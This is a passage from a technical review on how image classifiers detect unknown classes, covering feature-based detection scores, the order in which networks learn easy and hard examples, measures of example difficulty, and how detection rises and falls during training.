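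They also predicted that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same scaling for all classes, while each logit weights the features that matter to its own class. The largest logit did better on all five of their tests, scoring 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. This ranking doesn't hold for every network. Müller and Hein count Mahalanobis methods among the most effective for networks trained on ImageNet, although the results vary widely. On the same unknown images, FPR95 was 31.3% for one transformer and 58.2% for another with higher closed-set accuracy.

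The remaining prediction was that training on extra labelled classes would produce more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, treating 10 classes as known and 10 as unknown. They trained one network on only the known classes and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. The extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the detection score used only the logits of the 10 known classes. Many features also became more specialised. Five of the 384 were active on at most 2% of known images, whereas every feature in the network trained without the extra classes was active on at least 20%.

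That result fits the hypothesis but could also have another explanation. Some of the 80 extra classes probably resembled the unknown ones, so the network may have learned directly to give such images low scores for the known classes. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) also found that more diverse features can help, but only on small synthetic datasets.

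### The case against detection from a classifier

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, draw a harsher conclusion from the same starting point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on known classes rewards only features that help tell those classes apart.
2. An unknown input can therefore have the same features as a known one, even if the two look nothing alike.
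3. Any score computed from the features, including any score based on logits, gives identical features the same value.
4. Where the features do differ, the directions that separate known from unknown depend on the unknown classes, which are missing from training.
5. Uncertainty about which known label fits an input is not the same as uncertainty about whether any of them does.

Some researchers conclude that detectors that measure whether an input is atypical or hard to label are misspecified, because the question is whether the input comes from a different distribution. They also conclude that these detectors make errors that no better score can remove.

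To estimate how much the features of known and unknown images overlap, Li and colleagues collected features from four ImageNet-trained networks for ImageNet images and three sets of unknown images. For each pairing of network and unknown set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known features from unknown ones, and tested it on held-out features. Real detectors aren't trained on unknown features, yet even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as irreducible error, but this is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

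In a smaller test, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. In a two-dimensional projection, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Cats were the only animals in training, so any feature shared by cats and dogs was enough to tell a cat from a truck. No oracle result was reported for this test, so some of the failure may come from the distance measure.

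A developer who doesn't know what the unknowns will be can't choose the right directions in advance. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for a given set of unknowns, its AUROC on the ImageNet networks rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

Scores based on logits do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. Some ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so the network is unsure which label to choose. The scores distinguished these photographs from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also found high acceptance rates in text, but for inputs that an open-set system ought to accept. The model they tested classifies whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it also accepted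 over 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset that uses the same three labels as the model's training data.

### A limit that depends on the unknowns

These results suggest that detection is limited but still possible. If it were impossible, the oracle's AUROC would be close to 0.5. With the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the irreducible error on a difficult set of unknown classes was still over 5%. This puts the oracle's AUROC below 0.95, which would still allow a useful detector. A score that measures typicality can also help detect novelty. In Dietterich and Guyer's comparison, the largest logit reached AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.88.

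The argument does show that a classifier cannot be guaranteed to reject every unknown class. Some unknown class may share all its features with a known one, as in the earlier eczema example. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that rejection rules added after training cannot undo such an overlap. How often real unknown classes overlap with known ones has to be measured, because it depends on which classes the network learned and which it is later given.

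Features can also contain information that a detector cannot find without examples of the unknowns. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured this gap for documents, text and images, using signals that record how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained with labelled unknowns separated known from unknown with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors without such labels did worse. In the hardest text example, where the unknown class was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the labelled classifier scored 0.882 and the other detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60. Outlier exposure, which trains on images from outside the known classes, supplies some of the missing labels.

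### Features that the predicted class ignores

Some of the missing information may sit in features that the network has learned but barely uses for the class it predicts. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this idea the attenuation hypothesis. The products of features and weights that add up to a logit form a vector,

$$H_c(x) = F(x) \odot W_c$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A small weight attenuates its feature, making its product small. This helps with known classes, since a feature that identifies trucks shouldn't affect the dog logit. It also hides evidence that an object is unknown.

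For example, suppose a classifier for dogs and trucks is given an image of a robot dog. The robot has a muzzle, but it also activates a rivet detector at 5. Real dogs have no rivets, yet if the detector's weight for the dog class is 0.02, the rivets add only 0.1 to the dog logit. A score based on that logit misses the anomaly, but one that compares the whole feature vector with an average dog's can detect it.

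In an ImageNet network called Hiera-H, every feature had a substantial weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for at least one other. Most weights were closer to zero. To illustrate the consequence, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 images from one known class with the unknown images that the network assigned to it most confidently. The average logits were close, at 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones, although the feature vectors looked different. The researchers built a detection score, COSTARR, that compares $F$ and $H$ with their class averages and uses the logit. It averaged 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

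Their own tests of the parts support the hypothesis only modestly. In grading versions of the score, they counted a known image as a success only if the system accepted it and labeled it correctly. The unknown images came from NINCO, a dataset that researchers had checked for overlap with ImageNet.

| Information compared with class averages | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
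| Weighted features $H$ only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Raw features $F$ only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Both, with the logit (COSTARR) | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

In ResNet-50, the oldest of these networks, the raw features made a large difference. In the other two, $H$ alone did almost as well as $F$ alone. On Hiera-H, thresholding the largest logit scored 0.706, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the pattern of activations with a class average instead of summing the activations. Restoring the attenuated features contributed little.

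### Looking for novelty in the input

The attenuation hypothesis still relies on features that the network has learned. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to detect content for which it has none. They used B-cos networks, a design in which the whole computation for a given input collapses into a single linear transformation. Training pushes this transformation to line up with the parts of the input that drive the output, so it serves as an explanation of the network's response. If $\theta(x)$ is the explanation for an input $x$, the novelty score is

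$$G(x) = 1 - \cos\angle\big(\theta(x),\, x\big)$$

The score is high when much of the input does not line up with the explanation. Sivaprasad and Fritz added it to a familiarity score based on the distance to the nearest training examples. In one example, rockets were normal and aeroplanes were anomalies. Rockets and aeroplanes are close together in feature space, so the familiarity score alone accepted many aeroplanes as normal. The combined score detected more of them.

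The improvements on whole benchmarks were smaller. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the most similar CIFAR-100 classes as anomalies, AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.894 for the best earlier method. On a dataset of car models, it was 0.905, slightly below that method's 0.908. These were anomaly-detection tests with a single normal class, and the networks had also trained on examples of outliers, so the results don't show how well the score would work alongside a classifier with many known classes.

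Dietterich and Guyer had suggested another method, which is to train a detector to find any visually interesting region and flag the regions it finds that activate few learned features.

### What this means for foxes

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that a classifier will often mistake near unknowns for known classes. A fox, for example, has most of the features that raise the dog logit. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests on ImageNet, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.818 on the Easy set of unknown categories and 0.732 on the more similar Hard set. The size of that drop is uncertain, since Rabinowitz and colleagues report that over 40% of these splits overlaps with ImageNet's known classes. The hypothesis suggests that learning more specific features, which foxes would not activate, would reduce these errors.

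Li and colleagues' argument implies that detection has a lower ceiling for unknown classes that resemble known ones, especially when the known classes are as easy to tell apart as dogs and trucks. A network trained to distinguish a hundred dog breeds would need finer features, some of which might also distinguish foxes from dogs. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

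The attenuation hypothesis gives more reason for hope when the network has learned a useful feature for some other class. Slit pupils might help to identify cats, and a score that uses the raw features could then use them to reject a fox that the network labels "dog". This should work best with many varied known classes, and Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it only on networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A score based on unexplained input could in principle catch a fox even without such a feature, but the network can explain most of what a fox and a dog share, leaving only a small difference to detect.

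General-purpose features don't remove the difficulty. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues compared features from an unchanged pretrained network with those from one trained further on specialised images. The unchanged features had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from unrelated domains but 79.7% on unknown classes from the same domain. For the further-trained network, the figures were 38.9% and 61.8%. Training on the labels made images from unrelated domains harder to detect and unknown classes from the same domain somewhat easier. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a related result for learning without labels. Under idealised compression, detection must fail if the learning objective is independent of the labels that define the known classes.

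## The order in which networks learn easy and hard examples

A network learns its features gradually, and different training images shape them at different times. Easy examples are those the network classifies correctly early in training, and hard examples are those it gets right late or never. Typical examples, which resemble the rest of their class, are mostly easy. For instance, a cat-or-dog classifier usually gets ordinary dogs right within a few epochs, but it tends to learn the label of an unusual dog, or of a cat mislabelled "dog", much later or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

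### A shared order

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a simple network 100 times, for one epoch each, from new random weights. They counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. It got many of them right in almost every run and many others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples' error rates differed no more than chance would produce. A network that memorised its training set one item at a time should have shown the same pattern on real images.

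In another experiment, they gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. This is the usual argument for early stopping when labels are unreliable. As training went on, the boundaries between classes also became more intricate, and a growing share of held-out images lay so close to a boundary that an imperceptible change to the image could alter the network's prediction.

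Different networks learn examples in largely the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After a few epochs, either nearly all the copies got a given image right or nearly all got it wrong. If each copy had learned its own random subset of the images, the copies would have split on most of them. To compare architectures, they scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over training. The correlation between scores was 0.99 for two separate groups of ResNet-50s, 0.97 for ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 for ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with almost twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others. Text classifiers trained on 39,000 programming questions also learned them in a similar order to one another.

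This order depends on both the data and the type of model. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 examples in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, or drew points from two heavily overlapping distributions, each copy of the network learned the examples in its own order.

### Why common patterns come first

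Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, ranked images by their average loss over ten runs and compared the easiest tenth with the hardest. The easy images looked alike, while the hard ones varied. They attribute this to similar images having similar gradients. If a training set contains many white dogs and few black ones, the white dogs' gradients add up and dominate the first updates, so the network learns white dogs first.

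Networks learn examples with wrong labels more slowly. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), gradients from these examples point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel out early in training, while gradients from patterns shared by a class reinforce each other. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020) measured each image's regularity by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. This score had a rank correlation of up to about 0.9 with how quickly networks learned the image when it was included in training.

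Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic expressions at ten levels of difficulty, set by length. All ten levels were equally common, but the model still learned the easiest first and the hardest last.

### What one training step does to other inputs

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a formula for how training on one example changes a network's output for another. The version for logits is the simplest. Let $\phi$ stand for all the network's weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of each training step) and $y$ for the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. One step of gradient descent on example $x$ changes the weights by

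$$\Delta\phi = -\eta\,\nabla_\phi J(x)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the prediction error passed back through the network:

$$\nabla_\phi J(x) = \big(\nabla_\phi l(x)\big)^{\top}\big(S(x) - y\big)$$

If the step is small, the logits at another input $x'$ change by about $\nabla_\phi l(x')\,\Delta\phi$. Substituting the two expressions above gives

$$\Delta l(x') \approx \eta\,K(x', x)\,\big(y - S(x)\big), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\phi l(x')\,\big(\nabla_\phi l(x)\big)^{\top}$$

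The term $K(x', x)$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the network. It is large when changing the same weights would affect the logits of both. In general it is a matrix with a row and a column for each class, but it becomes a single number if training changes only the last layer. The gradient for that layer is the features multiplied by the prediction error, as Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) note in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, so the similarity is $F(x') \cdot F(x)$ if we ignore the biases.

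The last factor in the formula explains why hard examples dominate late in training. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an easy example and 0.2 on a hard one, the errors for the correct class are 0.01 and 0.8. If both examples are equally similar to $x'$, the hard one therefore has 80 times as much effect.

Suppose a cat-or-dog training set has 90 ordinary dogs and 10 odd ones, and the error on each image is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. At the start, the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the errors total 45 for the ordinary dogs and 5 for the odd ones. Later, when it gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for the ordinary dogs and 0.2 for the odd ones, the totals are 0.9 and 8. The odd dogs are still a tenth of the dog images but now account for about 90% of the error on them. Developers often lower the learning rate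 towards the end of training, which reduces every image's effect on the network's weights but leaves the ratio between the two groups unchanged.

The factor of 80 assumes equal similarity. Hard images are more varied, so each may strongly affect fewer other images than a typical image does. The formula also describes only one small training step, because $K$ changes during training. On MNIST, Ren found that the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after roughly the first 30 epochs.

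The formula doesn't depend on the class of $x'$, so training on $x$ moves the network's predictions for all similar inputs in the same direction. When Ren trained a network for one step on a picture of a 4, the probability of "4" also rose for a picture of a 9, but it hardly changed for a picture of a 0.

Late training on hard examples can also change how a network responds to unknown classes. Suppose that one of the odd dogs is a Shiba Inu, which looks rather like a fox, and that the network gives it a probability of 0.2 of being a dog. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a similarity of 50 between this image and one of a fox, one training step on the Shiba Inu raises the fox's dog logit by 0.4 and lowers its cat logit by the same amount. A step on an equally similar dog that the network already classifies with a probability of 0.99 would change each logit by only 0.005.

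### The path of a hard example

Training on neighbouring examples also changes a network's prediction for a hard example. To study this effect, Ren generated data from three overlapping clusters, one for each class. Because the clusters were known, Ren could calculate the true label probabilities at every point, which one-hot labels don't show. Ren then trained a small network on the data and recorded its predictions during training.

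For easy points, the predictions moved almost straight to the given label. For the hardest points, whose labels did not match their position, the predictions followed what Ren calls a zig-zag path, moving first towards the true probabilities and then turning towards the label.

The formula explains both parts of the path. Take a point labelled A in a region where 70% of points belong to class B, 20% to A and 10% to C. At first the network's predictions are uncertain for all of them, so each neighbour's error is about as large as the point's own. Because there are many neighbours, their combined effect moves the point's prediction towards 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. As the network learns the neighbours' labels, their errors shrink and their effect fades. The point's own error for class A is still about 0.8, and this gradually moves the prediction to A.

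In a run with 5,000 training points, most predictions were close to the true probabilities partway through training, but by the end the network had nearly memorised the labels. In a network trained on real photographs from CIFAR-10, the prediction for a hard image fluctuated so much that Ren had to smooth its path to look for a pattern.

Mislabelled photographs provide independent evidence for the same order. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The network at first classified many of the mislabelled images as their original class, and only later learned the random labels.

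### Measures of difficulty

Researchers measure difficulty in several ways, and the resulting rankings can differ considerably. A single measure can also rank examples differently at different points in training. Kishida and Nakayama compared the easiest tenth of CIFAR-10 images at the beginning of training with the easiest tenth at the end. Depending on the network, the two sets shared only 13% to 24% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

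The **epoch first learned** is the first epoch in which the network classifies an example correctly or, in a stricter version, the epoch after which it always does. The timing in a single run is noisy. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of only 0.52 between runs with different random seeds. Hacohen and colleagues found much higher agreement because they averaged over many networks. The choice of training algorithm may matter too. Hacohen and colleagues report that the shared order holds when the algorithm changes, but Maini and colleagues saw examples of different difficulty being learned together with Adam, a popular algorithm.

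In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often each example flipped from correctly to incorrectly classified during training. Once learned, 91.7% of MNIST images never flipped in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images. The number of flips correlated only moderately (0.56) with the time an example was first learned.

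Toneva and colleagues also trained a network alternately on 5,000 images that had never flipped and 5,000 that had. The network lost little accuracy on the first group while training on the second, but much more on the second while training on the first. This fits the idea that training on hard examples can help a network retain what it has learned about easy ones.

Baldock and colleagues measure an example's difficulty by its prediction depth in a trained network. After each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose activations are closest to the input's and take their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in all later layers. Images with a small prediction depth are usually learned early. In one architecture, the correlation between prediction depth and learning time ranged from 0.70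 to 0.83 across four datasets.

An image's depth, meaning the layer at which the network settles on a label, can differ according to whether the image was in the training set, and this difference helps to explain why the image is hard. Among the birds in CIFAR-10, small garden birds had a low depth in both cases. Birds flying against a blue sky looked like aeroplanes. When they were held out, the network settled early on a label that was usually wrong, but when they were in the training set, it settled on "bird" only in its late layers. Ostriches had a high depth when held out because they were ambiguous without their label, but a low depth once the network had trained on them because they were easy to connect with other birds. Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird had a high depth in both cases.

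**Second-split forgetting time.** Maini and colleagues divide the training set in half. They train a network on the first half until it gets every example right, then continue training on the second half alone. The measure is the epoch of this second stage after which the network never again classifies a given example from the first half correctly. Combined with learning time, it separates three kinds of hard example:

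| Kind of example | When the network learns it | What happens during training on the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Early | The network usually keeps it |
| Rare, from a small subgroup | Late | The network forgets it slowly |
| Mislabelled | Often late | The network forgets it quickly |
| Complex, from a subgroup that is harder to classify | Late | The network usually keeps it |

Similarity explains the difference between rare and mislabelled examples. Suppose the first half includes an ordinary cat labelled "dog". The second half contains many similar cats with the correct label, and training on them pushes the network's prediction for the mislabelled cat back towards "cat". A hairless cat resembles few examples in the second half, so training on that half changes its prediction little. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model.

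The measures differ greatly in how well they detect wrong labels. Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and calculated each measure's AUROC for separating mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. The AUROC was 0.94 for second-split forgetting time, 0.74 for learning time and 0.58 for the number of flips. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the number of flips scored 0.38 and 0.30, worse than guessing.

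That result seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues, who found that the images with the most flips were mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network may learn some mislabelled images so late that they have little time to flip. A low flip count can therefore mean that an example was very easy or very hard.

Second-split forgetting has its own weaknesses. A large network may forget nothing if the learning rate in the second stage is too low. Examples that are forgotten quickly also aren't always mislabeled. A network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes soon forgot aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, apparently because it relied on the background.

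### Mislabelled examples that networks learn early

Networks learn some wrong labels easily. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image of an aeroplane above a large area of sea, labelled "ship". The image resembles many images of real ships, so training on those raises its ship logit too. Similar images and its own label both push the prediction towards "ship" from the start, so the prediction should not zig-zag.

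Measurements in feature space support this explanation. Yuan and colleagues checked whether each mislabelled image was closer to the centre of its true class or the centre of the class it was mislabelled as. Of the mislabelled images the network learned early, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the mislabelled images learned earliest lowered test accuracy the most. They divided 20,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images into five equal groups by the order in which a network had learned them, then trained new networks on the same 30,000 correctly labelled images plus one of the groups. Even a network first trained only on correct labels learned the wrong labels in the earliest group fastest.

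How common such examples are depends on how the labeling errors arise. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended on the image, as it does when people confuse things that look alike. Arpit and colleagues assigned wrong labels at random, so an image rarely received the label of a class it resembled. Their finding that networks fit wrong labels late is therefore less certain to hold for ordinary human mistakes.

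## How the detection of unseen classes rises and falls during training

In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that image classifiers detect unknown inputs best partway through training. Detection then gets worse, even while the network is still improving at classifying known inputs. They attribute the decline to atypical images, which networks tend to learn later than ordinary ones.

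### The turning point at epoch 60

Zhu and colleagues trained DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, gradually lowering the learning rate from 0.1. As training went on, they measured FPR95 on three sets of images from outside the ten classes. Their detection score was the energy score, which combines all the logits. With the sign chosen so that known inputs score high, it is

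$$E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{l_k(x)}$$

When one logit is well above the rest, this is almost equal to the largest logit.

Detection reached a good level at about epoch 60, when the training loss was already small. FPR95 then rose, meaning that the network accepted more unknown images as known. The network became more confident about both known and unknown images, and their scores overlapped more at epoch 100 than at epoch 60.

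The test loss was still falling as detection worsened, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which performance on new images of the known classes gets worse. Two common remedies for overfitting, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training), made FPR95 worse on DenseNet-101 at every setting tried. On a Wide ResNet, most settings helped, but less than the method Zhu and colleagues designed for this problem.

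They found a better middle stage in other runs too. It appeared under four learning-rate schedules when they trained on CIFAR-100 and used nature photographs as unknowns. It also appeared when they trained the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it with house numbers and textures, and when they trained it on CIFAR-100 and tested it with nature photographs and two collections of scenes. They concluded that such a stage always exists.

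"Always" is a weak claim if it means only that some earlier checkpoint beats the last one, because the best of 100 fluctuating values will nearly always beat the last. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tested detectors after every tenth epoch and found that changes in the network that barely affected accuracy or loss could significantly affect detection. The sustained rise in FPR95 over several runs is better evidence than the existence of a best checkpoint. The replications used unknown images from unrelated datasets, so they don't show whether near unknowns follow the same curve.

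### An odd cat and a fox

Zhu and colleagues looked at the training images the network still misclassified at epoch 60 to find out what it was learning after that. These images lay close to the boundaries between classes, and many looked unlike the rest of their class. Learning them made the features of the known classes more varied, which could leave less room between those features and the features of unknown classes.

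This might happen in a network that classifies cats and dogs. Suppose one training image shows an odd cat with a long muzzle and reddish fur, and its features are close to a fox's. Training on that image also moves the fox's logits, according to the influence formula in the previous section. Suppose they move 80% as far as the cat's.

| Image | Cat and dog logits at epoch 60 | Energy score | Cat and dog logits at epoch 100 | Energy score |
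|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 6, −6 | 6.0 | 6, −6 | 6.0 |
| Odd cat | 1, 2 | 2.3 | 6, −3 | 6.0 |
| Fox | 1, 2 | 2.3 | 5, −2 | 5.0 |

At epoch 60, a threshold of 4 accepts the ordinary cat and rejects the fox. By epoch 100, the network has learned to recognize the odd cat, and the fox now passes the same threshold. The network classifies the fox as a cat with a softmax value of 0.999.

The example also shows why late learning need not be harmful. At epoch 60, a threshold of 4 rejects the odd cat, which is compatible with FPR95 only if such cats make up less than 5% of the known test images. If they were more common, the threshold would have to drop below 2.3, and it would then accept the fox too. In that case, learning the odd cats would improve detection, because their score ends up above the fox's and a threshold of 5.5 separates the two. This assumes that the network also learns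 to recognise odd cats outside its training set. Whether detection improves or worsens depends on how common the atypical images are and on whether their scores rise more than those of the unknowns.

Zhu and colleagues support their account with a theorem about two Gaussian clusters, one of known inputs and one of outliers. It assumes that the network detects unknowns as if it had trained on an imaginary set of outliers, whose closeness to the known data depends on what the network has learned. The theorem illustrates the idea but can't establish that real networks behave this way.

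### Tuning on typical or atypical images

In a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues took the network at epoch 60, continued training it on either typical images, which it already classified correctly, or atypical ones, which it mostly got wrong, and compared the results. They selected both groups using the network's loss on each training image. In the smallest CIFAR-10 groups, of 200 images each, the network classified 100% of the typical images correctly and 3.5% of the atypical ones before the additional training.

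Tuning on typical images gave a lower FPR95 in all twelve such comparisons, which covered two datasets, two architectures and three group sizes for each dataset. The difference was usually about 3 percentage points but ranged from 0.5 to 14.5.

The direction is consistent, but the design leaves room for other explanations. Tuning on a few hundred images seems to have damaged detection whichever group they came from. For DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 after tuning on typical images, compared with 0.92 for a network that completed all 100 epochs. Atypical images also produce larger prediction errors and so larger changes to the weights, and the extra harm may come from the size of those changes rather than from what the images show. A cleaner test would be to remove the atypical images from the full training set at epoch 60, continue training on the rest and see whether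 the decline disappears.

### Could the logits simply have grown?

A simpler explanation is that all the logits get larger, with no effect specific to atypical images, and this raises confidence on known and unknown inputs alike.

Higher confidence alone doesn't make detection worse, however. If every logit doubles, a known image's largest logit might rise from 8 to 16 and an unknown image's from 5 to 10, but the known image still ranks higher. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves every such ranking, so the AUROC and FPR95 of the largest-logit score don't change.

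The energy score differs slightly because it also counts the smaller logits. A known image with logits of 3 and 3 has an energy score of 3.69, just above the 3.53 of an unknown image with logits of 3.5 and 0. If all the logits double, the scores become 6.69 and 7.00, and the unknown image ranks higher. But the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10, so uniform growth can swap the order of two images only if their scores are fairly close. Uniform growth can also change rankings by the largest softmax value.

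The ODIN score gives a better test. It slightly alters the image and divides the logits by 10,000 before applying softmax. Because the divisor is so large, ODIN ranks images almost entirely by how far the largest logit is above the average logit, and uniform growth in the logits doesn't change that ranking. Yet when Zhu and colleagues applied their method for undoing late learning, ODIN's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.3% to 31.0%, so the method must have changed the scores of known and unknown images by different proportions.

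Uneven growth is therefore the more likely explanation. Atypical images may cause it, but training could also raise the scores of unknown inputs by discarding features that had distinguished them from known classes.

### Making a trained network forget

The method, called Unleashing Mask, tries to return a fully trained network to its better middle stage. It works in three steps:

1. Set a small random share of the weights in each layer to zero. For CIFAR-10 the share was 2.5%. Atypical images are more sensitive to such damage, so the network starts to misclassify them while still getting most typical ones right.
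2. Measure the damaged network's average cross-entropy on training images. This becomes the target loss, $\hat{\ell}$, which was about 0.10 for CIFAR-10.
3. Go back to the undamaged network and fine-tune it until its own average loss, $\ell$, is close to the target.

The fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UM}} = |\ell - \hat{\ell}| + \hat{\ell}$$

Suppose the trained network's loss $\ell$ is 0.02 and the target is 0.10. The objective is then 0.18, and raising $\ell$ lowers it, so training performs gradient ascent on the usual loss. If the loss overshoots to 0.15, ordinary gradient descent brings it back down. The method doesn't need to identify the atypical images, because Zhu and colleagues expect the losses on those images to rise most easily.

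Choosing the weights at random matters, because removing the smallest weights instead, as network pruning usually does, caused errors on images that were not especially atypical. Removing too many weights at random made the network fail on simple images as well.

Fine-tuning for forgetting reduces accuracy on the known classes. A pruning variant avoids this by keeping the original weights unchanged and learning which ones to switch off so that the loss reaches the target. The pruned network provides the detection score and the full network provides the label, so each image must pass through both.

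| Known classes and network | FPR95 before | FPR95 after fine-tuning | FPR95 with pruning variant | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 42.7% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 58.5% | 40.4% | 50.2% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 78.5% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 81.4% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 59.1% |

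The gains on CIFAR-10 came with a drop of about one point in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, which few developers would accept. DenseNet-101's AUROC on CIFAR-100 also fell slightly, from 0.763 to 0.762 with fine-tuning and to 0.756 with the pruning variant. On CIFAR-10, 20 epochs of fine-tuning worked about as well as 100. The method does use some outside data, because Zhu and colleagues chose the target loss with TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of other things.

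The explanation fits least well with the results on near unknowns, the unknown classes that resemble the known ones. If learning odd cats makes a network accept foxes, forgetting the odd cats should help most with these classes. On DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced FPR95 from 57.1% to 41.6% for textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% for nature photographs. For CIFAR-100, the most similar of the unknown datasets, FPR95 stayed at about 54.6% and AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.883. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, FPR95 rose from 82.2% to 89.6% and AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.661. After fine-tuning, the Wide ResNet detected near unknowns slightly better when trained on CIFAR-10 but much worse when trained on CIFAR-100.

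One possible reason is that forgetting also removes the detail that separates similar classes, as the large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests. *SmoothOperator* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a training method that concentrates on hard examples of the known classes, and tests it on unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones. At the same rate of wrongly accepted unknowns, the networks accepted and correctly labelled more known images. Hard examples may therefore hurt the detection of far unknowns but help with near ones, depending on how the network learns them.

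### Stages of one network and differences between networks

These results seem to contradict the finding by Vaze and colleagues that more accurate classifiers tend to detect unknown classes better. Zhu and colleagues reply that this correlation comes from comparing different finished networks, whereas the middle stage appears when they compare the same network at different points in training.

In their CIFAR-10 results, DenseNet-101 was slightly more accurate than the Wide ResNet and detected unknowns better, with a lower FPR95 (42.7% compared with 58.5%). After forgetting, both networks were less accurate but better at detection, and DenseNet-101 was still ahead on both measures.

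The distinction is sound, since a better architecture can improve both accuracy and the detection of unseen classes even if the last epochs of training improve only one. But the figures are weak evidence that better architectures improve both, because the networks differed in accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, about as much as repeated runs of the same network differ. DenseNet-101's large advantage in detection presumably comes from something other than accuracy.

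### Larger datasets and later work

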